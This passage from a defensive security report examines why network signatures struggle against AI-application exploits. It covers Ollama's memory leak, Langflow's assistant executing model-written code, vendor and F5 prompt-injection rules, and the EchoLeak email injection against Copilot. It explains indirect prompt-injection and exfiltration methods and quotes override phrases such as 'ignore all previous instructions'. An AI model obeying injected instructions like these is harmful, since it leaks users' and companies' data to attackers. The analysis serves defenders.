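| `POST /api/blobs/sha256:…` | Uploads the crafted file | The false size in the header |
| `POST /api/create` | Builds the model and reads past the data | A model name that is a web address |
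| `POST /api/push` | Sends the model, with the stolen memory, to the attacker's server | The same name, and the connection going out |

The public record describes the first two steps less exactly than Cyera does. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* both say that the attacker's file is supplied to `/api/create`. In Cyera's account, the request to `/api/create` only refers to a file that is already on the server. A rule written from the public record alone might look for the GGUF header in that request and miss it.

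### Inspecting a model file

In theory, this flaw is very well suited to a vulnerability signature, because every attack must declare more data than the file contains, and no valid model does. The signature would not depend on a field that legitimate users also fill in, or on guessing which Python code is malicious.

This comparison is hard to write as a rule. Suricata's rule language can read a number at a known position, do arithmetic with it and jump ahead by a length it has read. But the tensor descriptions come after a variable number of other entries, each with its own length, and there may be hundreds of tensors to check. Checking them requires a loop, which an ordinary rule doesn't have, so a vendor would need a script or a decoder written for GGUF. Ollama's fix makes the comparison far more easily because the server has already parsed the file.

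A full model usually runs to gigabytes, but Suricata by default inspects only the first 100 kilobytes of a request body. In an ordinary language model, the header also contains the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 entries, so the tensor descriptions may start several megabytes into the file. Suricata would stop inspecting before it reached them.

The crafted file doesn't need a vocabulary or much tensor data, so it can be small enough for the sensor to inspect completely. A rule could flag GGUF uploads that are implausibly small for a model, using only the first few bytes of the body and the length stated in the request. But the flaw doesn't require a small file. An attacker could avoid the rule by using a full-size model, where the false number could be beyond the part the sensor inspects.

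Raising the limit also makes the sensor hold more of every stream in memory. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22258* (2026) describes a case in another protocol where crafted traffic could make Suricata expand a buffer until it ran out of memory and the system killed the process. The default depth of 1 mebibyte should have protected TCP connections by capping the buffer, but an operator who had raised the depth to inspect model files would have weakened that protection.

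Ollama's upload request also includes the file's SHA-256 digest in its path, so a sensor can recognise a known malicious file without reading its contents. Such a signature matches only that exact file, since changing one byte changes the digest.

The later requests are easier to match because they are short, their paths are fixed, and traffic to Ollama is often unencrypted. In Cyera's attack the model's name is the address of the attacker's server, which resembles the trick Zenity Labs saw in Ollama's download function. Some companies may legitimately push to a private registry this way, but an operator would know whether theirs does. A rule that blocks outside requests to download models could also cover the upload, create and push functions. An outbound rule or firewall that permits only known registries would stop the transfer. The stolen memory would still be in a model file on the server's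 disk, so somebody would have to find and delete it.

### Sixty-eight days without a CVE

According to NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February but did not flag it as a security update in the release notes. Cyera had warned Ollama about the danger of a silent fix. On 2 March, Cyera applied for a CVE from MITRE, which runs the numbering system. It still had none in late April, so it turned to another body, Echo, which assigned one within two days.

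The CVE record is dated 4 May, 68 days after the fix. During that time, anyone could have compared the old and new versions of Ollama's open-source code to see what had changed, but a rule writer who waited for CVEs had no record to work from. Vulners' *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists public exploit code from 5 May and a second exploit from 7 May.

Searches turned up no rule for this exploit from Cisco Talos, Emerging Threats, Trend Micro or Fortinet. One may still exist, because Cisco Talos doesn't always put the CVE number in a rule's name. The closest match is *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a detection rule for Elastic's monitoring software that raises an alert when an Ollama server accepts a connection from an outside address. It doesn't look for this exploit or block traffic, but it would show an operator that outside addresses can reach the server.

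Sources disagree on how many servers that applies to. Cyera estimates 300,000, well above the totals from SentinelLABS and Censys. Cyera also says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but Elastic and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-7482* both give local-only access as the default. Operators who installed Ollama from a ready-made container have the most reason to check, because the container may have changed that default.

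## Langflow's assistant and code execution through a prompt

In all the earlier Langflow code injections, the attacker put Python in the request. In March 2026 Langflow's developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker send ordinary sentences and have a language model write the Python. In Langflow's assistant, a chat pane, a user describes a component (one of the blocks in a workflow) and a model writes the code for it. The server ran the model's code as part of checking it, before showing it to the user.

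GCVE's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026) reproduces the developers' advisory, GHSA-v8hw-mh8c-jxfc, which credits kexinoh, a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, with finding the flaw. The flaw, CVE-2026-33873, affects Langflow versions up to 1.8.1.

### From a sentence to a running program

CERT-Renater's *Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026) includes enough of Langflow's source code to follow a request through the server. The user's message arrives in a POST request to a path ending in `/assist`. A harmless one might look like this:

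```
POST .../assist
{"flow_id": "...",
 "input_value": "Create a component that removes
                 duplicate links from a list"}
```

Optional fields set the model and the number of retries. Langflow sends the message to the model and searches the reply for a code block. It gives priority to the first block that contains the words "class" and "Component", as a Langflow component normally would, and passes the selected block to `validate_component_code()`.

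That function parses the code, imports the modules named in it and runs its top-level definitions with `exec()`. A second `exec()` builds the component's class. The validator then creates an instance of the class, which runs the class's start-up code. According to a comment in the source, this last step is there to catch mistakes such as overlapping input and output names.

The model's code could therefore run at three points before the user saw it. The first `exec()` appears to be the same line of Langflow's source that attackers reached through CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in public workflows.

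The table follows the data past the four sensor positions from the first section.

| Step | What crosses the network | Where a sensor could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes to the assistant | Ordinary sentences | Position 1, before the application |
| Langflow sends the prompt to the model | Ordinary sentences | Position 2, between application and model, if the link is readable |
| The model replies | Python | Position 2, on the same condition |
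| Langflow extracts the code and runs it | Nothing | Nowhere, because this happens inside the server |
| The code contacts another machine | Whatever the code sends | Position 3 for internal services, position 4 for the internet |
| Langflow returns the code to the user | Python | Position 1, after the code has run |

The attack appears as code only in the model's reply, before the server runs it. If the model runs on the same machine as Langflow, that reply never reaches a network sensor. Langflow's documentation includes an example of this setup, in which Ollama serves the assistant's model locally.

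### A request with no code in it

A rule for the 2025 flaw could match a path and a field named `code`, because the client sent the code that the server ran. With the assistant, the server runs code that the model writes from the prompt in `input_value`, which can hold any text. A rule could still match Python if an attacker pasted it into the prompt and asked the model to repeat it, but the attacker only needs to describe what the code should do. A model may refuse an openly malicious request, but legitimate components also read files, use environment variables and contact web addresses, so a harmful request may look ordinary.

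An attacker can write in a language other than English, because Langflow's streaming version of the endpoint, `/assist/stream`, first uses a model to translate the message and decide whether the user wants a component or an answer to a question. A rule that matches English words would miss a request in Korean that the assistant can handle.

The generated code varies too. Langflow's documentation warns that users may get different code when they run its example prompt. One pattern could match all the payloads Trend Micro collected in 2025, because the attackers had copied the same exploit. An attacker who copies a prompt for the assistant also sends the same text each time, but the Python the assistant generates may be different on every server.

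### What the attacker needs

The advisory describes the flaw as "authenticated or feature-reachable". An attacker needs a valid token, cookie or API key to reach the assistant, and must also influence the model's output. Langflow's auto-login setting could supply the token. The server also needs a working connection to a model. The developer may be the only person able to exploit the flaw on their own laptop, but on a shared server it exposes each user to the others.

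MITRE's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which probably overstates what a logged-in attacker gains. Langflow users can write their own components, and Langflow's *Block custom components* calls it expected behaviour that "every regular user effectively has code execution on the host" unless the operator restricts them. Version 1.9 both added the switch for blocking custom components and fixed the assistant (Langflow, 2026), so on a vulnerable server most people with an account could already run Python without asking a model for it. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray.

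The flaw matters more if the operator relies on an IPS. Even if a rule drops outside requests to the older code-checking endpoint, an attacker with an account could get the same result through the assistant, at a path the rule doesn't cover.

It also matters if the attacker has no account but can get text into the model's input. In version 1.13, the assistant's model receives the user's open workflow as context. If earlier versions did the same, a workflow downloaded from a stranger could contain instructions for the model. The user would ask an innocent question, and the server would run the stranger's code without any malicious request passing position 1. The advisory doesn't describe this attack, but its condition about influencing the model's output covers both this attack and a tampered model.

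There is little sign that anyone has exploited the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-33873* includes a CISA assessment from 1 April that lists no exploitation and rates the flaw as not automatable. CISA's first assessment of the 2025 flaw was similar, but it later changed. But Langflow presented the assistant as a new feature of 1.9, so few people may have used it in the vulnerable versions.

### What a signature could still match

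A rule could match the assistant's path, which would work regardless of the prompt or the model's output. Like the path rules for the earlier Langflow flaws, it suits a server whose users are all inside the network. It would have been most useful between 24 March, when the developers published the advisory, and 13 April, when Langflow announced version 1.9. In current versions, an operator can instead turn the assistant off, which makes its endpoints return a "not found" error. A path rule limited to outside clients would miss the attack through a downloaded workflow, because the request comes from an employee.

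At position 2, a rule could look for code in the model's reply, specifically a class name, because Langflow's validator rejects code in which it can't find one. But every successful reply to a legitimate request for a component also contains a class name. A rule that dropped replies containing a Python class would stop the assistant from generating components, and could interfere with any other workflow on that server that asks a model for code.

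A narrower rule would match only dangerous functions, but the example in Langflow's documentation shows how hard it is to choose them. The user asks for a component that looks up web page titles, and the model writes about a hundred lines of Python that import a networking library and fetch whatever addresses the user supplies. A rule against network access would block this code, while a rule against functions that start other programs would allow it but would also allow code that read the server's keys and sent them to an attacker.

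Even a well-chosen pattern may not match, because many model servers can send a reply in fragments as the model generates it, each in its own JSON wrapper. A function name may be split between two fragments, with wrapper text in between. Reassembling the TCP stream doesn't join the halves, so the sensor needs a decoder for the model's interface. A gateway designed for model traffic is more likely to have one than a general-purpose IPS.

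Outbound rules for callback services and known bad addresses would work only after the code had started, as they did against the public-workflow flaw. A stricter policy could allow connections only to the model provider and a few known services. This would stop many thefts, but it would break the web-page component, because its users choose the addresses. It also would not stop code from deleting files or changing other people's workflows.

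### Earlier cases

Developers had made this mistake before. LangChain, a popular framework for LLM applications, had a maths feature in which a model turned a question into Python and the program ran it, so an attacker could ask for code that did something other than arithmetic (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain's developers replaced the Python step with a library that evaluates only numerical expressions. In 2024, Vanna.AI, a tool for asking questions about databases, had a similar flaw in its chart feature, which ran Python written by a model (CVE-2024-5565). Its maintainer advised running the feature in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

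Langflow had an advisory for a similar flaw a month before the assistant's advisory. OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026) describes how the CSV Agent block always set LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` option to true. This gave the model a tool for running Python, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on the server. OSV rates this flaw 9.8, higher than the assistant's, partly because the attacker needs no account. Corgea's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* recommends turning the option off by default or removing it.

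LangChain's developers limited what the generated text could express, Vanna.AI's maintainer told operators to limit what the code could reach, and the advice for the CSV Agent was to stop running code unless someone had asked for it. None of these fixes involves recognising a malicious prompt.

### Checking code without running it

The advisory for Langflow's assistant recommends removing all execution from validation. If the server only parses the code, validation can't run the attacker's program, however the prompt is worded. This fix depends only on how the server handles the model's reply, so it doesn't require a signature to classify every new prompt correctly.

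The repair reduces accuracy somewhat. In Langflow's sample component, the input and output names are plain text in the source, so a parser could find a clash by comparing them. If a component generates its names at runtime, the parser can't compare them, and the user discovers any clash later.

The advisory also tells developers to treat all model output as untrusted input, as web developers already do with what people type into forms. Anyone who contributes text to the prompt may control part of the reply, so a reply to an employee may deserve no more trust than the least trustworthy document the model read.

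When the user does want to run the component, the advisory recommends explicit approval and a hardened sandbox, separate from the main server process. A sandbox can limit the damage even if nobody has detected that the code is malicious. If it holds no keys and can't open the server's files, a malicious component has little to steal. This protection depends on the code staying inside the sandbox, and Invariant Labs' *Code Validation* lists sandbox escape among the risks of generated code.

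Approval is weaker protection because the user has to notice the harmful line among perhaps a hundred harmless ones. In version 1.13, users can inspect a component before adding it to their workflow, but they can also turn on automatic approval, which persists across sessions.

Langflow doesn't seem to have fully carried out the advisory's first recommendation. IBM's bulletin *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* (5 August 2026) reports that versions up to 1.10.3 ran the assistant's code during validation, before the user approved it (CVE-2026-9196). Those versions include 1.9.0, which was supposed to contain the fix for the earlier flaw. IBM doesn't explain how the two flaws are related, so the March fix may have been incomplete or a later change may have undone it. OpenCVE's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation*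 (2026) shows that CISA had not listed the newer flaw as exploited.

The same bulletin describes a flaw in Langflow's security scan of the syntax tree (CVE-2026-17632). Such a scan doesn't run the code, but it differs from the advisory's repair if the server then runs whatever passes. In that case the scan would have to detect every dangerous piece of Python, so it would act as a signature inside the application and could miss variants just as other signatures do.

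Langflow also had an optional mode that ran only trusted component templates, so it didn't need to recognise bad code. The server identified each template by only part of its SHA-256 digest, so an attacker could craft different code that matched (CVE-2026-9201). IBM recommends version 1.11.0 or later for all three flaws. The developers evidently kept working on the problem after that release, since NewReleases' *langflow-ai/langflow v1.11.5* lists further "generated-code boundary hardening".

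Langflow now lets only superusers create custom components by default. It warns that its sandbox setting is no substitute for restricting who can write them. The restriction does little on a server with auto-login enabled, because auto-login makes any visitor a superuser.

A sandbox can also make network rules more useful. If generated code runs on its own machine or network segment, its traffic has a separate source address, and the operator can apply a strict outbound policy to that address alone. The web-page component would still need an exception, but the rest of Langflow could keep its normal internet access.

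## Juniper and F5 rules that match words in prompts

None of the repairs to Langflow's assistant depended on recognising malicious prompts, but some network security companies sell signatures that try to do so. Juniper Networks and Check Point both list IPS rules for prompt injection, and in March 2026 a member of F5's user community published a script that scores prompts passing through F5's proxies. Juniper and Check Point keep their patterns private, but anyone can read the script and work out what it would match.

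### Juniper's entries for ChatGPT and Gemini

Juniper Networks released a signature for prompt injection against ChatGPT on 7 January 2025, and it gives the same date for a signature that covers Google's Gemini. It also has rules for two flaws in Flowise, which, like Langflow, is a tool for building LLM applications on a canvas. It released the rule for CVE-2025-59528 in November 2025 and added the one for CVE-2025-34267 in January 2026.

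| Juniper rule | Severity | Recommended action | "Recommended" field |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompt injection | Minor | None | False |
| Gemini prompt injection | Info | None | False |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | Critical | Drop | False |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-34267 | Critical | Drop | True |

All four entries give the false positive rate as "Unknown". The "Recommended" field doesn't separate prompts from code either, since one Flowise rule is outside the recommended set, as Juniper's Langflow rule was. The advised action does differ. An operator who follows Juniper's advice drops an attack on Flowise but lets a suspicious prompt through, presumably with a log entry. For that operator, the second factor in the coverage calculation is zero for prompt injection, however good the pattern is.

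Juniper doesn't explain the low ratings, and the descriptions are little help because all four contain the same sentence about command injection and arbitrary code execution. That sentence fits Flowise but poorly describes a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its instructions. The two prompt entries also mention "a known vulnerability" without giving a CVE.

Without the patterns, we can't tell which words the rules match, or whether they also require the address of OpenAI's or Google's service. If they do, the sensor needs decrypted outbound traffic, which many companies don't have.

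### Other vendors

Check Point's equivalent, *LLM Prompt Injection* (2024), is a month older than Juniper's. It rates the threat as High but gives no CVE and lists nothing under "Who is Vulnerable?". It describes an attacker who can "execute arbitrary prompts", which every chatbot user can do. Check Point's entries for ordinary bugs are more specific. For example, *Ollama Information Disclosure (CVE-2025-51471)* (2025) names the flaw and the affected version, 0.6.7.

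A search found no general prompt-injection rule from Snort, Emerging Threats or Fortinet, although one could exist under a less obvious name. However, Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-01-15* (2026) lists a Snort rule for one particular flaw. Rule 1:65694 covers code injection through LangChain's LLMMathChain, a maths feature that used to run Python written by a model. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw as prompt injection that leads to code execution and scores it 9.8 out of 10. The rule's name doesn't include the CVE number, but both concern the same feature.

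The rule came two years and nine months after the CVE, and Cisco Talos ships it disabled. The six other new rules with the same "1:" prefix are also disabled, so the setting probably doesn't reflect Talos's view of matching on prompts. LangChain is a library, and applications built on it can use any URL path, so the rule must depend mainly on what the request contains. If it matches Python in the prompt, it would miss an attacker who only describes what the Python should do.

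Another Cisco Talos rule, *SERVER-WEBAPP BerriAI LiteLLM command injection attempt*, covers a flaw in LiteLLM, a proxy for model traffic. According to Cisco Talos, the rule matches POST requests to a test endpoint if the Host header contains special characters that can bypass the login. An attacker can't rephrase a Host header the way they could a prompt, and Cisco Talos knows of no false positives.

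Palo Alto Networks describes a trained model that scores prompts, but it is unclear whether the company also has a signature for them. According to Fortinet's documentation, signatures rest on the premise that any attack comes down to specific commands in a specific order, which a rule can describe. This is true of the Langflow exploits, which need a specific path and field, but not of an English request that a model will follow in many different wordings.

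### A scoring script for F5's proxies

F5's BIG-IP is a proxy that companies put in front of their applications and can program with scripts called iRules. Kostas Injeyan's *LLM Prompt Injection Detection & Enforcement* (2026) is an iRule for requests to language models. Injeyan wrote it for a contest at an F5 conference on 10 March 2026, and it won the grand prize. Contestants had less than six hours to build and submit their entries (F5, 2026).

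The script treats a request as going to a model if it is a POST or PUT with a JSON body and its path contains one of a few strings that model interfaces use, such as `/chat/completions` or `/messages`. The proxy then collects up to a megabyte of the body, about ten times Suricata's default limit.

Next the script decodes the JSON and extracts each message's text and role. The role shows whether the text is supposed to come from the developer, the user or the model. The script's patterns therefore run on the text that the model will read, without JSON's escape characters. The script lets a request with no list of messages through unscored, so it doesn't cover interfaces that use another format.

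Each message then earns points:

| What the script finds | Points |
|---|---:|
| High-tier pattern, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions | 30–35 each |
| Medium-tier pattern, such as "hypothetically speaking" | 20–25 each |
| Low-tier pattern, such as "without restrictions" | 10–15 each |
| A claim of authority or a new role, such as "I authorize you" (user messages only) | 20 |
| A known attack word in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits | 35 |
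| Invisible characters | 25 |
| Words with a space after every letter | 20 |
| A user message over 3,000 characters, or over 8,000 | 10 or 15 |

The first message counts in full and later ones at 80%. A second system message adds 25 points, and more than 20 user messages add 10. The script acts when the total reaches 40. No single pattern scores that high, so one suspicious phrase shouldn't stop a request. This improves on a plain list of forbidden phrases, which is roughly what another contest entry, *AppWorld 2026 iRule Comp*, provides.

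The operator can choose to block, sanitize or only log. Blocking returns an error that includes the score and the names of the matching patterns. This helps a developer whose request was innocent, but it gives an attacker the same information. Sanitizing removes the matching text and forwards the rest. Injeyan advises operators to log first, adjust the patterns and only then block, although the script blocks by default.

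Neither Injeyan's post nor F5's announcement gives any test results, such as a detection rate or false alarm rate, although the judging criteria included working correctly and handling edge cases. Injeyan posted version 2.0 the next day, and the comments under it are congratulations.

### What version 1.0 does to ordinary messages

Readers can work out some scores by hand from the published code of version 1.0. Injeyan wrote one high-tier pattern to catch markers from the chat format of Meta's Llama models. But the script ignores capitalization and word boundaries, so this pattern matches the letters "inst" and "sys" even inside other words. Another high-tier pattern matches "system", "user" and "assistant".

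| Message | What matches | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Ignore all previous instructions | The override phrase (35) and "inst" (35) | 70 |
| Please install the system update | "inst" and "sys", which count once (35), and "system" (30) | 65 |
| What are the arguments against tipping? | "inst" in "against" (35) | 35 |
| You are a helpful assistant | "assistant" (30) | 30 |

The script would block the request about the update. It would allow the question about tipping if it came alone, but in an application that uses the common system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the total is 30 + 0.8 × 35 = 58, and the user gets an error.

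Scores also build up over a conversation, because the application usually resends earlier messages and the script counts them again. Two messages that mention a "user" are enough to reach the threshold. The script then blocks every turn until the application drops the old messages.

Sanitizing leaves in phrases it should remove. The script removes matches one tier at a time, but it starts from the original text each time and keeps only the last result, so only the low-tier phrases disappear. A message telling the model to ignore all previous instructions would arrive unchanged. When the script rewrites a request, it rebuilds the body from the messages alone and loses everything else, including the name of the model.

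Version 2.0 may have fixed some of these faults, and it would be unfair to expect finished software from one evening's work. An operator who followed Injeyan's advice to start in log-only mode would notice the false alarms within minutes. The sanitizing faults are harder to notice because a log of scores doesn't show what the model received.

### One instruction, many wordings

Better patterns would stop the script from matching "against", but attackers could still evade it by rewording their instructions. The script's main override pattern accepts any of 3 words after "ignore", then any of 9, then any of 10, so it covers 270 phrases. If an attacker's instruction has ten places where any of five words would do, it can be written in 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, ways, even without changing the order of the clauses or switching to another language. The script's word lists contain only English,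 some of it reversed or in Base64.

Researchers have measured pattern rules on collections of test prompts, with very different results. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports the lowest detection rate. Corll wrote 75 regular expressions covering ten categories of attack. They caught 14.1% of the attacks, and 99.2% of the prompts they flagged were attacks. Corll reports testing on 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts, but these two percentages can't both come from that set. Catching 14.1% of 248 attacks means catching 35, and with even one false alarm, at most 97.2% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. Corll may have tested the patterns on a larger collection.

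*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested a set of regular expressions on applications that fetch documents and add them to the prompt. The patterns caught 68.8% of the attacks but also flagged 12.9% of the harmless text. The gap between 14.1% and 68.8% probably reflects how broad each set of patterns was and how closely the test attacks resembled known ones.

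*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested rewording on 50 business documents that a language model generated from templates, 30 of which contained a paraphrased injection. The detector combined regular expressions with a component that scores substitutions, so it was more flexible than a plain word rule. It caught 22 of the 30 injections and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. It found all six attempts to steal data and all six to misuse a tool, but only three of six attempts to override the model's instructions and one of six to extract the system prompt. Data theft may be easier to catch than an override because the attacker may have to mention the data, while an override needs no particular noun. With only six documents per attack type, these differences are only suggestive.

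### Text that mentions an attack

Pattern matching also can't distinguish an instruction from a quotation of one. The F5 script scores any article that quotes "ignore all previous instructions" at 70 or more, the same as a real attack. Security staff, teachers and developers writing documentation are the most likely to trigger the rule, and they have good reasons to discuss attacks.

Trained models also flag harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with nearly perfect scores on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. They drew that set from public collections to provoke false alarms, and they warn against treating the result as a rate for normal traffic.

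In an indirect injection, the text alone doesn't determine whether a sentence is a quotation or an instruction. A web page can contain the sentence "send the customer list to this address" as an example in a security course or as an attack on AI agents that read the page. The outcome depends on whether the model acts on the sentence, and the sensor scans it before that happens.

### How many alerts would be real

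Even a small false alarm rate is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and it applies to prompts without any change. Write *b* for the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* for the share of attacks that the rule catches, and *f* for the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The chance that an alert is real is then

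P(attack | alert) = *d b* / (*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*))

If an application receives 1,000,000 prompts and 100 of them are attacks, a rule that catches 90% of the attacks produces 90 true alerts. If the rule also flags 1% of the other 999,900 prompts, it produces 9,999 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
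|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Detecting every attack would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0% if the false alarm rate stayed at 1%. For nine in ten alerts to be real, the rule can flag no more than one harmless prompt in 100,000. The regular expressions that flagged 12.9% of harmless text would produce about 129,000 false alerts in this example if ordinary traffic resembled the test documents.

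The result depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of prompts were attacks, 48% of the alerts from the same rule, with its 1% false alarm rate, would be correct. Attacks might be that common on a public chatbot that people enjoy teasing. But however common attacks are, a blocking rule with that false alarm rate refuses one harmless prompt in a hundred.

It is also hard to show that a rule's false alarm rate is low enough. If a rule flags none of *n* harmless prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Flagging none of Corll's 276 harmless prompts would therefore still allow a rate of about 1.1%. To support a claim of 0.001%, the tester would need about 300,000 harmless prompts that resemble the customer's own traffic, so Juniper's "Unknown" may be accurate.

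Code injection attacks are just as rare, but their rarity is less of a problem for the rules that detect them. Very few requests on a company's network contain the path of Langflow's code validator. If the company doesn't run Langflow, none should, so the false alarm rate is close to zero before the rule checks the request body.

### An argument from shellcode

Security researchers dealt with payloads that took many forms long before anyone attacked a chatbot. Shellcode is a short piece of machine code that an attacker puts in a program's memory and makes the program run. Attackers learned to encode each copy differently and put a small decoder in front. The decoder has to run without being decoded first, so it seemed to be the only part a signature could match.

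In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Yingbo Song and colleagues found that working decoders can vary so much that the whole class is probably intractable to model, whether with fixed strings or statistics. They suggested modelling normal content instead and treating departures as suspicious.

If that is true of machine code, which has to obey a processor's rules, it is probably even more true of sentences. But the argument depends on the attacker being able to use any decoder that works, and fewer decoders work against a program that accepts only a narrow range of bytes. The evidence also comes from experiments with the methods known at the time, so it doesn't prove that no model could succeed.

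It also doesn't show that signatures fail against attacks that carry shellcode. The attacker still has to reach the flaw, perhaps by overfilling a field, and a vulnerability signature can match that step and ignore the shellcode. Similarly, the rules for Langflow's code validator can match the path however the Python varies. Prompt injection is harder to match than the comparison with shellcode first suggests, because the sentence that reaches the model is also the payload, which leaves no separate step for a signature to match.

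It may be better in one respect. Every working decoder runs, but not every rewording works on the model, so the attacker can't choose freely among the ten million versions. How much this narrows the choice would depend on the model and change with each new release.

Song and colleagues' recommendation is practical for some LLM applications. If a form asks for an eight-digit order number, the application can reject anything else, and eight digits are too few to contain an injection. Normal input can't be defined that narrowly for an assistant that accepts any question.

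### An argument from meaning

One could reply that the filter should match meaning, so that every paraphrase counts as the same instruction. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov and colleagues argue that this can't work in general. They are mainly concerned with filters on a model's output, which try to stop it from giving out forbidden information. Their argument about encoded answers runs roughly as follows:

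1. A model that follows instructions well can also follow an instruction to transform its answer, for example with a cipher.
2. The user knows the transformation and can reverse it afterwards.
3. The filter sees only the transformed answer, whose meaning depends on a key that the filter may not have.
4. A filter that permits such strings may let forbidden content through, and one that rejects every string which could hide something has to reject nearly everything.

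They add that the meaning of a text can be undecidable, which means that no program can determine it correctly for every input. If the text is a program, for instance, no general method can determine everything it would do. They also describe "mosaic" attacks, in which a user asks for several harmless pieces and assembles them into something the filter would have blocked.

The first step assumes a capable model, and the second assumes a user who wants the forbidden information enough to decode it. The second step doesn't directly apply to indirect injection, because the victim won't decode anything for the attacker. The attacker can instead rely on the model to decode an incoming instruction. If the same prompt contains the key, a filter as capable as the model could also decode the instruction. But the operator would then pay for a second large model, which might itself follow the attacker's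 instructions.

The argument's larger limit is that it concerns guarantees. It shows that any filter of this kind will fail on some input, but not how often real attackers send such input. People still find antivirus software useful, even though perfect virus detection is also undecidable. The argument doesn't make the base-rate problem better or worse either, since a filter that can misjudge infinitely many possible strings may still misjudge very few of the prompts it receives.

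The argument from encoding also applies to filters that judge meaning. *LLM Censorship* treats limits on form separately. An application that lets a model choose only among twenty approved replies doesn't need to interpret anything, although a patient user might still extract information from the sequence of choices. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that censoring a model is a security problem and call for adapting classical security methods to it. A sandbox, like the one recommended for Langflow's generated code, is one such method.

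### Where word rules are worth having

The best argument for word rules is that attackers copy existing exploits and prompts. The Langflow attackers reused one public exploit, and the scanners GreyNoise observed kept sending the same few questions. A rule that matches a circulating prompt stops attackers who send it without rewording it.

Such rules also need little computation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for injections in more than 1.2 billion web pages. The researchers rejected trained detectors as too computationally demanding at that scale. Instead, they used a list of 3,963 phrases, built by varying the verbs, targets and other parts of known attacks. This approach suits a survey better than a blocking rule because researchers can discard harmless matches afterwards, whereas an IPS has to block or allow traffic immediately. The survey also couldn't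 count injections that used none of the phrases.

Speed matters for a device that inspects every request. Corll's 75 patterns took less than a millisecond, while a small trained model from Meta took a median of 49 milliseconds on the same task. A regular expression also can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't get a prompt approved by including instructions to approve it. Corll recommends that the first layer of a defence exclude any model an attacker could influence this way, and uses patterns alongside a simple trained classifier.

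An analyst can also see why a word rule fired. If the F5 script blocks the question about tipping, the log shows which pattern matched, and the operator can correct that pattern in a configuration list without changing the code. After an incident, the operator can add the attacker's sentence to the same list and be protected within minutes instead of waiting days for a vendor's rule.

A word rule is most reliable when the defender chooses the words. A developer can put a random string in the system prompt and have the proxy block any reply that contains it. No ordinary reply would include the string, so the false alarm rate should be practically zero. The rule catches every attack that makes the model repeat its instructions word for word, but it misses paraphrases.

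## EchoLeak and the injection that arrives by email

Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot can't put a secret string in the system prompt, because Microsoft writes the prompt and runs the model. Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers an employee's questions using the emails, chats and files the employee can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

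### From an email to an outgoing request

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before answering an employee's question, it searches their mailbox, chats and files for relevant text and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in their mailbox. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as the company's confidential documents.

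*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the Aim Security team's attack. Their email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into a web address. When an employee later asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email, the model followed the instructions. In an early version of the attack, the address was a link in Copilot's answer, so the data was sent out only if the employee clicked it. In the final version, it was the address of an image, which the browser loaded automatically, so the data was sent out as soon as the answer appeared.

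The attack got past all three of Microsoft's relevant defences: a classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load images.

The researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim does have to use Copilot, and the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an employee who asks it something at least occasionally. The paper's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but this means only that the researchers demonstrated it on a commercial product. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, saw it as an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen products.

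### A fix before the disclosure

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day the research came out. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, says Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw on its side and customers have nothing to install. It lists no exploitation, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Both statements rest mainly on Microsoft's word, since the company probably holds most of the logs that would show an attack.

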